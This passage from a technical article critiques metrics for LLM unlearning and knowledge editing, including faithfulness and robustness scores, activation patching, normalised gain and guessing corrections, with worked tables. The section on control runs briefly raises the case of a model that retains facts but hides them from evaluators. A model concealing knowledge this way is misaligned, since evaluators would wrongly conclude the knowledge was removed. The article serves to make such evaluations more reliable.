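The paper prints the first fraction inverted, but its explanation fits this version. If quantization doubles a metric's score, the model probably had the knowledge before quantization and the metric failed to detect it, so $Q$ is 0.5. If relearning raises the score by 0.4 in an unlearned model and by 0.2 in a retain model, the unlearned model regained the facts faster than a model learning them for the first time, so $R$ is also 0.5.

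The overall score is the harmonic mean of faithfulness and robustness, and robustness is the harmonic mean of $Q$ and $R$. A harmonic mean is low if either part is low. The table shows some of the results. Its last row is calculated for a useless metric that gives every model the same score.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
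| Exact memorization | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a reworded answer | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| ROUGE | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Min-K++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |
| Same score for every model | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Extraction strength, which measures how little of the correct answer a model must be given to complete the rest, came first. A model that needs the first two words of a ten-word answer scores about 0.8. Exact memorization is the share of correct tokens under teacher forcing. Min-K++, a membership-inference attack based on the least likely tokens in a text, came last.

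Dorna and colleagues changed the truth ratio's formula to measure how strongly a model prefers the true answer, and they didn't compare the result with a retain model. This version had the highest faithfulness, but that isn't direct evidence that forget quality is faithful.

The useless metric beats Min-K++ and roughly ties with two other membership attacks, which scored 0.66 and 0.67. Dorna and colleagues recognise that a constant score would be perfectly robust, and chose the harmonic mean partly to penalise it. But guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, not 0, so the penalty is mild. (The calculation treats a metric that never moves during relearning as fully robust, since the formula would otherwise divide zero by zero.)

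They also dropped a third robustness test, which read answers from one of the model's middle layers, because of a ceiling effect. In that test, 11 of the 12 metrics scored at least 0.99.

### A metric based on activation patching

Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, propose a metric that uses a model's internal activations instead of its answers. They start with the full model, which learned everything, and record the probability it gives to the key words of a correct answer, such as "historical fiction". At one layer, they replace its activations at those words with the retain model's and measure the drop in log-probability, $\Delta^{\text{ret}}$. They repeat this with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta^{\text{unl}}$. The score for one question is

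$$\text{UDS} = \frac{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta^{\text{unl}}_l / \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l,\ 0,\ 1\right)}{\sum_l \Delta^{\text{ret}}_l}$$

The sums cover layers where $\Delta^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05, and "clip" limits each ratio to between 0 and 1. At layer 13, the retain model's activations lowered the log-probability by 1.30, but those of an unlearned model trained to say "I don't know" lowered it by only 0.30. The ratio is 0.23, so most of the information needed for the answer was still present at that layer. The full model's later layers may supply some of the answer, but this affects both runs, so comparing them should remove most of the effect.

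To check the scale, Lee and colleagues scored models that had never seen a known share of the forget set.

| Share of forget set never seen | Llama 1B | Llama 3B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.002 | 0.008 | 0.000 |
| 10% | 0.153 | 0.151 | 0.101 |
| 50% | 0.496 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the first and last rows are close to guaranteed, because those rows compare the full model and the retain model with themselves. The middle rows do test the metric, and their scores are close to the true shares. This is stronger evidence than showing that the metric separates two pools, because it shows that the metric also detects partial differences.

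### How the choice of test changes the ranking

Lee and colleagues also repeated the OpenUnlearning tests with 20 metrics and 150 unlearned models, but changed the robustness formulas. They objected that the original $Q$ penalises a score only when it rises. Quantization can make a model write worse, which lowers ROUGE even if its knowledge is intact, and the original formula counts that as perfect stability. Their version penalises changes in both directions:

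$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m_{\text{after}} - m_{\text{before}}|}{m_{\text{after}} + m_{\text{before}}}$$

If ROUGE falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the original formula gives 1 and the new one gives 0.67. The new relearning formula differs from the original in the same way. Chen and colleagues used the original approach to evaluate 13 metrics for a model that handles images. These are the overall scores from the three studies.

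| Metric | Dorna and colleagues | Lee and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | – | 0.95 | – |
| BLEU | – | – | 0.95 |
| Extraction strength | 0.85 | 0.88 | – |
| Truth ratio | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| Probability | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| ROUGE | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| Min-K++ | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.49 |

BLEU and ROUGE both measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the reference. Word overlap did best on the image benchmark but poorly in the second study, where ROUGE scored below the 0.67 that a constant metric would get. The truth ratio also fell below 0.67 in that study because its relearning score dropped from 0.43 to 0.23, although its faithfulness stayed at 0.95. Extraction strength did well in both studies that included it.

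The studies used different unlearned models as well as different formulas. Lee and colleagues calculated faithfulness in the same way and on the same benchmark as the original study, but got 0.82 for exact memorization instead of 0.90. With only 30 models in each pool, an AUC around 0.9 has a standard error of roughly 0.04, so small gaps between metrics are weak evidence of a real difference.

UDS came first in a comparison that its inventors designed, and it had the advantage of using a retain model as a reference. That advantage alone doesn't explain the result, because CKA, which compares the overall geometry of two models' activations, used the same reference and came last with a score of 0.05.

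### What control runs cannot settle

The models in a control run are often easier to tell apart than the ones an evaluator cares about. The models in Dorna and colleagues' first pool had trained on the data five or ten times, and those in the second had never seen the correct facts. An unlearned model may fall between these, or may know the facts but not reveal them. Neither pool contained a model trained to hide what it knew. The TOFU model that Kim and colleagues trained to refuse had a word overlap of only 0.020 on the forget questions, so ROUGE would have classified it with the models that lacked the knowledge. An evaluator can add such a model to the first pool, and a good metric should still classify it as having the knowledge.

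For facts that a model learned in its original training, there is usually no retain model and no second pool. Lee and colleagues tested a version of UDS without the retain model. It ranked the 150 unlearned models almost exactly as the full version did (rank correlation 0.994). But the scores no longer had a fixed upper end, so an evaluator could tell which of two models had forgotten more but not whether either had forgotten enough. All 150 models had learned the facts in a short fine-tuning run, and the ranking may be less reliable for knowledge learned over months of training.

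Control runs also share the main experiment's scoring errors. If a judge counts a warning followed by harmful instructions as a refusal, it will make the same error on the untouched model, the sham intervention and the positive control, and the results may look consistent. Someone has to read a sample of the answers to find that kind of error.

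## Correcting scores for the starting point and combining them

An evaluator who has scored a model before and after an intervention can subtract one score from the other, but the difference mixes successes the model gained with successes it lost. Write $s_0$ for the share of prompts on which the untouched model succeeds and $s_1$ for the share on which the changed model succeeds. If the intervention turned a share $g$ of the failures into successes and lost a share $l$ of the successes, then

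$$s_1 = s_0(1-l) + (1-s_0)\,g$$

The first term is the successes that survived, and the second is the new ones. If nothing changed, $g$ and $l$ are both zero and $s_1 = s_0$.

Many combinations of $g$ and $l$ give the same two scores. The table shows both shares for the earlier example of two editors that each raise a model from 40 to 60 right answers out of 100.

| Before and after the edit | Careful editor | Careless editor |
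|---|---|---|
| Right, then right | 40 | 10 |
| Right, then wrong | 0 | 30 |
| Wrong, then right | 20 | 50 |
| Wrong, then wrong | 40 | 10 |
| Share of failures fixed ($g$) | 33% | 83% |
| Share of successes lost ($l$) | 0% | 75% |

An evaluator should report all four counts. Readers can use them to calculate both scores as well as $g$ and $l$, and to run the paired test that an earlier section applied to refusals. If the metric gives partial credit, the evaluator can instead report the total of the rises and the total of the falls.

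When a paper gives only $s_0$ and $s_1$, the identity still sets limits on $g$:

$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{s_1-s_0}{1-s_0}\right) \le g \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{s_1}{1-s_0}\right)$$

The lower limit assumes that the model lost as few of its earlier successes as possible, and the upper limit assumes that it lost as many as possible. In the comparison of ten editors by Liu and colleagues, the untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct had an efficacy of 38.1 on zsRE. MEMIT raised it to 92.3, so it must have fixed at least 88% of the failures. WISE raised it to 40.6, which is compatible with fixing anything from 4% to 66% of them. (Editing papers often score zsRE token by token, in which case these are shares of tokens, not of whole answers.)

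A small change in a specificity score can also hide larger changes in individual comparisons. MEMIT lowered the same model's neighbourhood score on CounterFact from 89.3 to 87.7. By the same reasoning, the edited model got wrong between 1.8% and 13.8% of the comparisons that it had got right before editing.

### Dividing the gain by the headroom

Substituting the identity into the formula for normalised gain shows how it depends on $g$ and $l$:

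$$G = \frac{s_1-s_0}{1-s_0} = g - \frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,l$$

An intervention that does nothing scores 0, and one that leaves no failures scores 1. If the model loses none of its earlier successes, $G$ equals the share of failures the intervention fixed.

For MEMIT on zsRE, the gain is $92.3 - 38.1 = 54.2$ points and the headroom is $100 - 38.1 = 61.9$, so the normalised gain is 87.6%. WISE gains 2.5 points out of the same 61.9, or 4.0%. MEMIT's efficacy is a little over twice WISE's, but its normalised gain is more than 20 times as large.

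The next table applies the formula to three of the editors on both datasets. All figures are percentages.

| Editor | CounterFact: efficacy | CounterFact: normalised gain | zsRE: efficacy | zsRE: normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 7.6 | 0 | 38.1 | 0 |
| WISE | 18.0 | 11.3 | 40.6 | 4.0 |
| RLEdit | 57.8 | 54.3 | 71.0 | 53.2 |
| MEMIT | 97.4 | 97.2 | 92.3 | 87.6 |

RLEdit's efficacy is 13 points higher on zsRE than on CounterFact, but its normalised gains on the two datasets are almost equal. The higher zsRE score therefore comes from what the model could do before the edit. WISE's efficacy is more than twice as high on zsRE as on CounterFact, but its normalised gain is only about a third as large.

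Normalised gain never changes the ranking of editors tested on the same model and prompts, because they all share the same $s_0$. It is useful for comparing results across datasets or models, but these comparisons are still rough because the formula treats every remaining point as equally hard to gain. If a model already gave the easy answers before editing, the remaining ones may be harder to edit.

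Negative values need a different denominator, the starting score. On rephrased zsRE questions, the untouched model scored 37.6, and WISE lowered this to 2.0. The normalised gain is −57%, which can be mistaken for a partial failure because the lowest possible value from that starting point is −60%. Dividing the fall by the starting score shows that the model lost 95% of its original score. An average of WISE's 4.0% on the edited questions and −57% on the rephrased ones would be hard to interpret, so falls and gains are better reported separately.

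### When there is little headroom

Normalised gain becomes unstable when the untouched model has few failures. The formula multiplies the fraction of successes lost by $s_0/(1-s_0)$, which is 0.6 for a model that starts at 38.1% and 32 for one that starts at 97%. Losing one success in 100 lowers normalised gain by 0.6 percentage points for the first model and 32 percentage points for the second.

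The refusal scores from Glass and colleagues' experiment, with 100 harmful prompts per model, show how misleading normalised gain can be. Llama-3.2-3B went from 97 refusals to 99, a normalised gain of 67%. SOLAR went from 60 to 79, a normalised gain of 48%. Llama-3.2-3B gets the higher score even though its change of two prompts could easily be chance and SOLAR's change of 19 is unlikely to be. Llama-3-8B fell from 98 to 96 and gets −100%, also from a change of two prompts.

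With $n$ prompts, each prompt changes the normalised gain by $1/(n(1-s_0))$, which is 33 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B and 2.5 for SOLAR. An evaluator can calculate this before the experiment. If the untouched model fails on fewer than about 30 prompts, each one changes the gain by more than three points, and reporting the counts alone is probably better.

Normalised gain should not be used for specificity, where the goal is to keep the starting score. MEMIT's fall from 89.3 to 87.7 on CounterFact would become a normalised gain of −15%, although it lost less than 2% of its starting score.

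### Measuring forgetting from the starting score

For unlearning, the improvement is a fall, so the starting score itself is the natural denominator. Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026), in *Learning What to Forget*, define three scores this way. A language model grades each answer between 0 and 1 for how well it matches the reference. For a forget question, they try several rewordings, both alone and after some examples from the retain set, and keep the highest grade, $J_W$. For a retain question, they average the grades over the rewordings to get $J_{\text{avg}}$. Then

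$$\text{FQ} = \left[1-\frac{J_W}{J_W^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+ \qquad \text{RD} = \left[1-\frac{J_{\text{avg}}}{J_{\text{avg}}^{\text{orig}}}\right]_+ \qquad \text{UQ} = [\text{FQ}-\text{RD}]_+$$

"Orig" marks the untouched model's scores, and $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero. FQ (forget quality) is the share of the forget score that unlearning removed, not the p-value that TOFU calls by the same name. RD (retain degradation) is the share of the retain score that unlearning destroyed, and UQ (unlearning quality) is the difference between FQ and RD. A method that does nothing scores 0 on all three.

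In their example, a model ends with a forget score of 0.2. That is a 78% reduction if the untouched model scored 0.9 but only a 50% reduction if it scored 0.4, and the raw score doesn't show the difference.

Replacing negative values with zero gives a method that does proportionally more harm than good the same score as the untouched model. On RWKU, the benchmark about celebrities, the DPO method had an FQ of 12.3% and an RD of 17.0%, but its UQ is 0. Yüce and colleagues remove negative values because accidental increases are usually errors by the grading model. But the same errors can make an ineffective method look slightly effective, and removing only the negative values pushes its average above zero. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting the signed values.

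UQ also covers only the forget and retain questions. On TOFU's largest split, JensUn had the second-highest UQ (88.3), behind the paper's own method, ATWU (91.7). But in a blind comparison on general instructions, JensUn's responses had a win rate of 11% against the untouched model's, counting ties as half a win. In the paper's text, the runner-up is RMU (85.9), presumably because JensUn damaged the model so badly.

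### Allowing for guesses

These scores assume that complete forgetting means a grade of zero, but a model that never learned the material can still guess. On four-option questions its expected accuracy is 25%, which Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, treat as the best possible result for unlearning. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the accuracies before and after unlearning and $c$ is the accuracy of pure guessing, the corrected score is

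$$\text{Corrected forgetting} = \frac{a_0-a_1}{a_0-c}$$

This is the share of the model's knowledge that disappeared, assuming the model guesses at random whenever it lacks the answer. Under that assumption, it can answer a share $k = (a-c)/(1-c)$ of the questions without guessing, and dividing the fall in $k$ by its starting value gives the formula above.

The correction makes a large difference to the WMDP results that Thaker and colleagues listed for RMU (in per cent).

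| Subject | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fall relative to start | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 63.7 | 31.2 | 51 | 84 |
| Cybersecurity | 44.0 | 28.2 | 36 | 83 |

Without the correction, RMU seems to have worked much better in biology than in cybersecurity, but the corrected results are almost the same. The untouched model knew less about cybersecurity, so guessing accounted for more of its starting score.

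Pure guessing may not be the right floor if the wrong options contain clues. A retain model's score is a better floor where one exists, and it also works for open-ended questions. A retain model would probably score well above zero on Yüce and colleagues' forget score, which takes the highest of many grades, because a single lucky guess about something like an author's birthplace can raise it. The highest grade is also more likely to include a mistake by the grading model. When people checked 440 of that model's verdicts, they found 15 errors, eight of which were false positives.

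Suppose the untouched model scores 0.9 and both the retain model and the unlearned model score 0.2. FQ is 78%, which suggests that the unlearning is incomplete, but the corrected score is 100%. A corrected score well above 100% means the model gives the right answer less often than one that never learned it, and an evaluator should investigate this rather than count it as extra success. Like normalised gain, the formula is unreliable when the range is small. If a model starts at 27% on four-option questions, two points above chance, its forgetting score rises by 50 percentage points for every point of accuracy it loses.

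### Questions that the model failed once

Removing the questions that a model already answers correctly brings its null score to zero only if the model would fail the remaining questions again. Suppose the model has a 50% chance of answering each question correctly on each run. An evaluator runs the test once, keeps the questions the model failed, applies an editor that does nothing and retests the model on them. The score is now about 50%, as if the editor had fixed half of the errors.

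Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The evaluator selected the questions partly because the model had bad luck on them, and that bad luck doesn't repeat. Huang and colleagues largely avoided this problem in their verified errors by removing random variation from the models' answers, but many evaluators want to test a model with the randomness it will have in normal use.

Most models are less erratic than the one in this example. Suppose a model always fails 60 of 100 questions, always gets 20 right, and gets each of the other 20 right half the time. The table shows what happens if the evaluator keeps only the questions the model failed in every pre-test.

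| Number of pre-tests | Questions kept, on average | Success on the next run, with nothing changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 7.1% |
| 3 | 62.5 | 2.0% |
| 5 | 60.6 | 0.5% |

Repeated pre-tests help because they remove most of the questions the model sometimes gets right. They can't help with the completely erratic model, because five pre-tests would still leave about three of its 100 questions, and it would get those right half the time.

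So the evaluator also needs a fresh baseline $s_0$, which she gets by running the untouched model once more on the questions she chose. She can't use the pre-test score, which is zero because she kept only questions the model failed. With the erratic model, the fresh baseline would be about 50%, and an editor that did nothing would show no gain. She should use the same prompts and grading in the pre-tests and the final test, since a change in either can also turn earlier failures into successes.

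The same thing happens in reverse when an unlearning test keeps only the questions a model got right. Suppose a model knows the answers to half of 100 four-option questions and guesses the rest. On average, it gets 62.5 right, including 12.5 lucky guesses. If it guesses afresh on a second run, it will get about 53 of those 62.5 right, so its score on the kept questions falls by about 15% without any unlearning.

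Random variation also affects the paired counts. Two runs of the erratic model, with no change between them, would give $g$ and $l$ of about 50% each. An evaluator should therefore report the four counts for two runs of the unchanged model alongside those for the intervention.

### Averaging success and specificity

Editing papers often combine efficacy, generalization and specificity into one number. The arithmetic mean adds the three and divides by three. The harmonic mean, which *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* used for its combined score, is

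$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{E}+\frac{1}{G_n}+\frac{1}{S}}$$

where $E$ is efficacy, $G_n$ generalization and $S$ specificity. Its sensitivity to low values means that an editor can't make up for failed edits with perfect specificity.

In Liu and colleagues' comparison, using the harmonic mean instead of the arithmetic mean lowers the untouched model's combined score on CounterFact but not on zsRE. On CounterFact the model scored 7.6, 10.5 and 89.3. The arithmetic mean is 35.8, which is high for a model that hasn't been changed, and the harmonic mean is 12.6. On zsRE it scored 38.1, 37.6 and 38.6, and both means are 38.1. The harmonic mean penalises unequal scores, and the zsRE scores are nearly equal.

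The zsRE scores have a second problem. Their specificity metric compares answers with a reference, and the untouched model scores only 38.6 on it. The table compares the usual means with a corrected one, which uses normalised gain for efficacy and generalization, and top-1 overlap with the untouched model for specificity. The flawless editor is a hypothetical one that makes every edit, passes every rephrasing and changes nothing else.

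| Editor on zsRE | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Corrected harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched | 38.1 | 38.1 | 0 |
| RLEdit | 59.0 | 53.8 | 4.7 |
| MEMIT | 74.7 | 66.3 | 66.0 |
| PMET | 77.2 | 70.3 | 30.2 |
| Flawless | 79.5 | 65.3 | 100 |

MEMIT and PMET both score higher than the flawless editor on the ordinary harmonic mean because they raised the model's agreement with the reference answers. Agreement rose from 38.6 to 43.3 with MEMIT and to 47.8 with PMET, while the flawless editor left it at 38.6. PMET had changed the most likely first token on 87% of the unrelated prompts.

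The corrected mean gives the untouched model 0 and the flawless editor 100, and it ranks MEMIT well above PMET. It may penalize PMET too heavily, since harmless changes of wording also lower top-1 overlap. It also can't handle a negative gain, such as WISE's on the rephrased questions, so an evaluator would have to report that as a failure instead of averaging it. An arithmetic mean of the corrected scores would still give the untouched model 33.3, because its overlap with itself is 100.

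### Dividing forgetting by damage

Some combined scores are ratios. Liang and Li (2025), in *Grokked Models Are Better Unlearners*, test whether unlearning works better on "grokked" image classifiers, which have trained far beyond the point where they fit their data, until their accuracy on new images suddenly improves. Their Unlearning Effectiveness Score is

$$\text{UES} = \frac{\text{fall in forget accuracy}}{\text{fall in test accuracy}\times\text{fall in retain accuracy}}$$

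Suppose one method lowers forget accuracy by 0.9 and the other two accuracies by 0.02 each. Its score is $0.9/(0.02 \times 0.02) = 2{,}250$. A method that hardly does anything might lower them by 0.01, 0.001 and 0.001, and its score is $0.01/(0.001 \times 0.001) = 10{,}000$. The second method scores higher because it caused almost no damage, although it also caused almost no forgetting. For a method that did nothing, the formula divides zero by zero.

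The scores also depend on the units. In percentage points, which Liang and Li use, the same two methods score 22.5 and 100.

Their results on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, include several such cases. "Fine-tuning" means further training on the retain set alone. The changes are in percentage points, and the retrained model's score is calculated from its published accuracies.

| Model and method | Share to forget | Change in forget accuracy | Change in test accuracy | Change in retain accuracy | UES |
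|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokked, fine-tuning | 30% | −11.0 | −0.7 | −0.003 | 5,514 |
| Grokked, gradient ascent | 30% | −98.3 | −54.1 | −60.1 | 0.03 |
| Retrained without the forget set | 30% | −19.7 | −12.2 | −16.9 | 0.10 |
| Not grokked, fine-tuning | 15% | +7.4 | +9.6 | −0.006 | 128 |
| Grokked, fine-tuning | 15% | −9.4 | +6.5 | −0.004 | −362 |

The score of 5,514 depends on a fall of 0.003 percentage points in retain accuracy. SVHN has about 73,000 training images, so the fall amounts to roughly two more misclassified images, and one fewer mistake would have about doubled the score.

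Fine-tuning may still deserve to rank above gradient ascent. The retrained model never saw the forget images, but it classifies 80.3% of them correctly because it learned from similar ones. Fine-tuning left forget accuracy at 89.0%, much closer to the retrained model's than gradient ascent's 1.7%. But the retrained model scores only 0.10 because it was less accurate overall than the grokked model, so a high score doesn't show that a method came close to retraining.

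The last two rows are in the wrong order because of the signs. One classifier became better at recognising the images it was supposed to forget, and its test accuracy also rose. Both changes counted as negative, so dividing one by the other gave a score of 128. The grokked classifier forgot some of the images and improved on the test set, but it scored −362.

A difference is safer than a ratio because a small denominator can't inflate it. Yüce and colleagues subtract relative damage from relative forgetting, so a method that hardly changes anything scores close to zero. The separate values for forgetting and damage should still appear beside the difference, since heavy forgetting with moderate damage can give the same result as moderate forgetting with no damage.

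### Two interventions in either order

Developers may need to apply several interventions to one model, for example correcting some facts and then compressing the model to save memory. Kolbeinsson and colleagues tested combinations of editing, unlearning and compression in both orders. Write $A$ and $B$ for the scores on some metric in the two orders, with 1 as the best possible score. At a single setting, their two measures are

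$$\text{Order sensitivity} = |A-B| \qquad \text{Order-free error} = 1-\max(A,B)$$

(The paper prints a minimum in the second formula, but its description and results fit a maximum.)

Two interventions that do nothing leave the model unchanged in either order, so their order sensitivity is a perfect 0. Kolbeinsson and colleagues also report order-free error to guard against this. If the untouched model had an edit success of 0.38, the two interventions would have an order-free error of 0.62, and a reader could see that something was wrong.

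Two destructive interventions can look just as stable. The table shows edit success when the researchers combined fine-tuned edits with three unlearning methods. Gradient difference is gradient ascent with extra training to preserve other answers.

| Unlearning method | Order sensitivity | Order-free error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | .07 | .93 | 1.00 |
| Gradient difference | .67 | .01 | .68 |
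| RMU | .01 | .00 | .01 |

Gradient ascent seems much less sensitive to order than gradient difference only because almost no edits survive it in either order. With gradient difference, one order works nearly perfectly. Adding the difference between the two orders to the error in the better order gives the error in the worse order. This sum ranks the three methods sensibly, and two useless interventions would score 0.62 on it, with no credit for being consistent.

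The safeguard is weaker in the paper's summary. Kolbeinsson and colleagues count how often each editor beats the others on either measure, and when the editors are combined with compression, MEMIT leads fine-tuning by 14 wins to 9. Four of MEMIT's wins are for an order sensitivity of .00 on specificity, where its order-free error is .96 or .97, so its score was consistent but very low. Without those four wins, its lead would shrink to 10–9. MEMIT may not have caused the low score, since the metric compares answers with a reference and the unmodified model may also score poorly on it.

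They do warn against relying on general tests such as MMLU. Combining MEMIT with a compression method called Wanda gave an order sensitivity of .00 on MMLU but .24 on edit success. If neither intervention changes a test's score much, the order in which they are applied won't change it much either.

### What to report

Evaluators should score the untouched model with the same formula they use for the interventions and report the result in the same table. The last column below shows what that score should be, apart from random variation.

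| Result | What to report | Score for doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| New behaviour, such as edits or refusals | All four paired counts, with normalised gain if the untouched model has enough failures | Gain of 0 |
| Behaviour to keep | Share of earlier successes lost and agreement with the untouched model | Loss of 0 and agreement of 100%, so never report these without a measure of success |
| Forgetting | Fall in score divided by the distance from the start to a retain model or to guessing | 0 |
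| Questions the model failed earlier | Number of pre-tests, number of questions discarded and a fresh baseline run | The fresh baseline score |
| Combined score | Its formula, its separate parts and the untouched model's result | 0, if the formula corrects for the starting point |
| Two interventions together | Score in each order and for each intervention alone | The untouched model's score in both orders |
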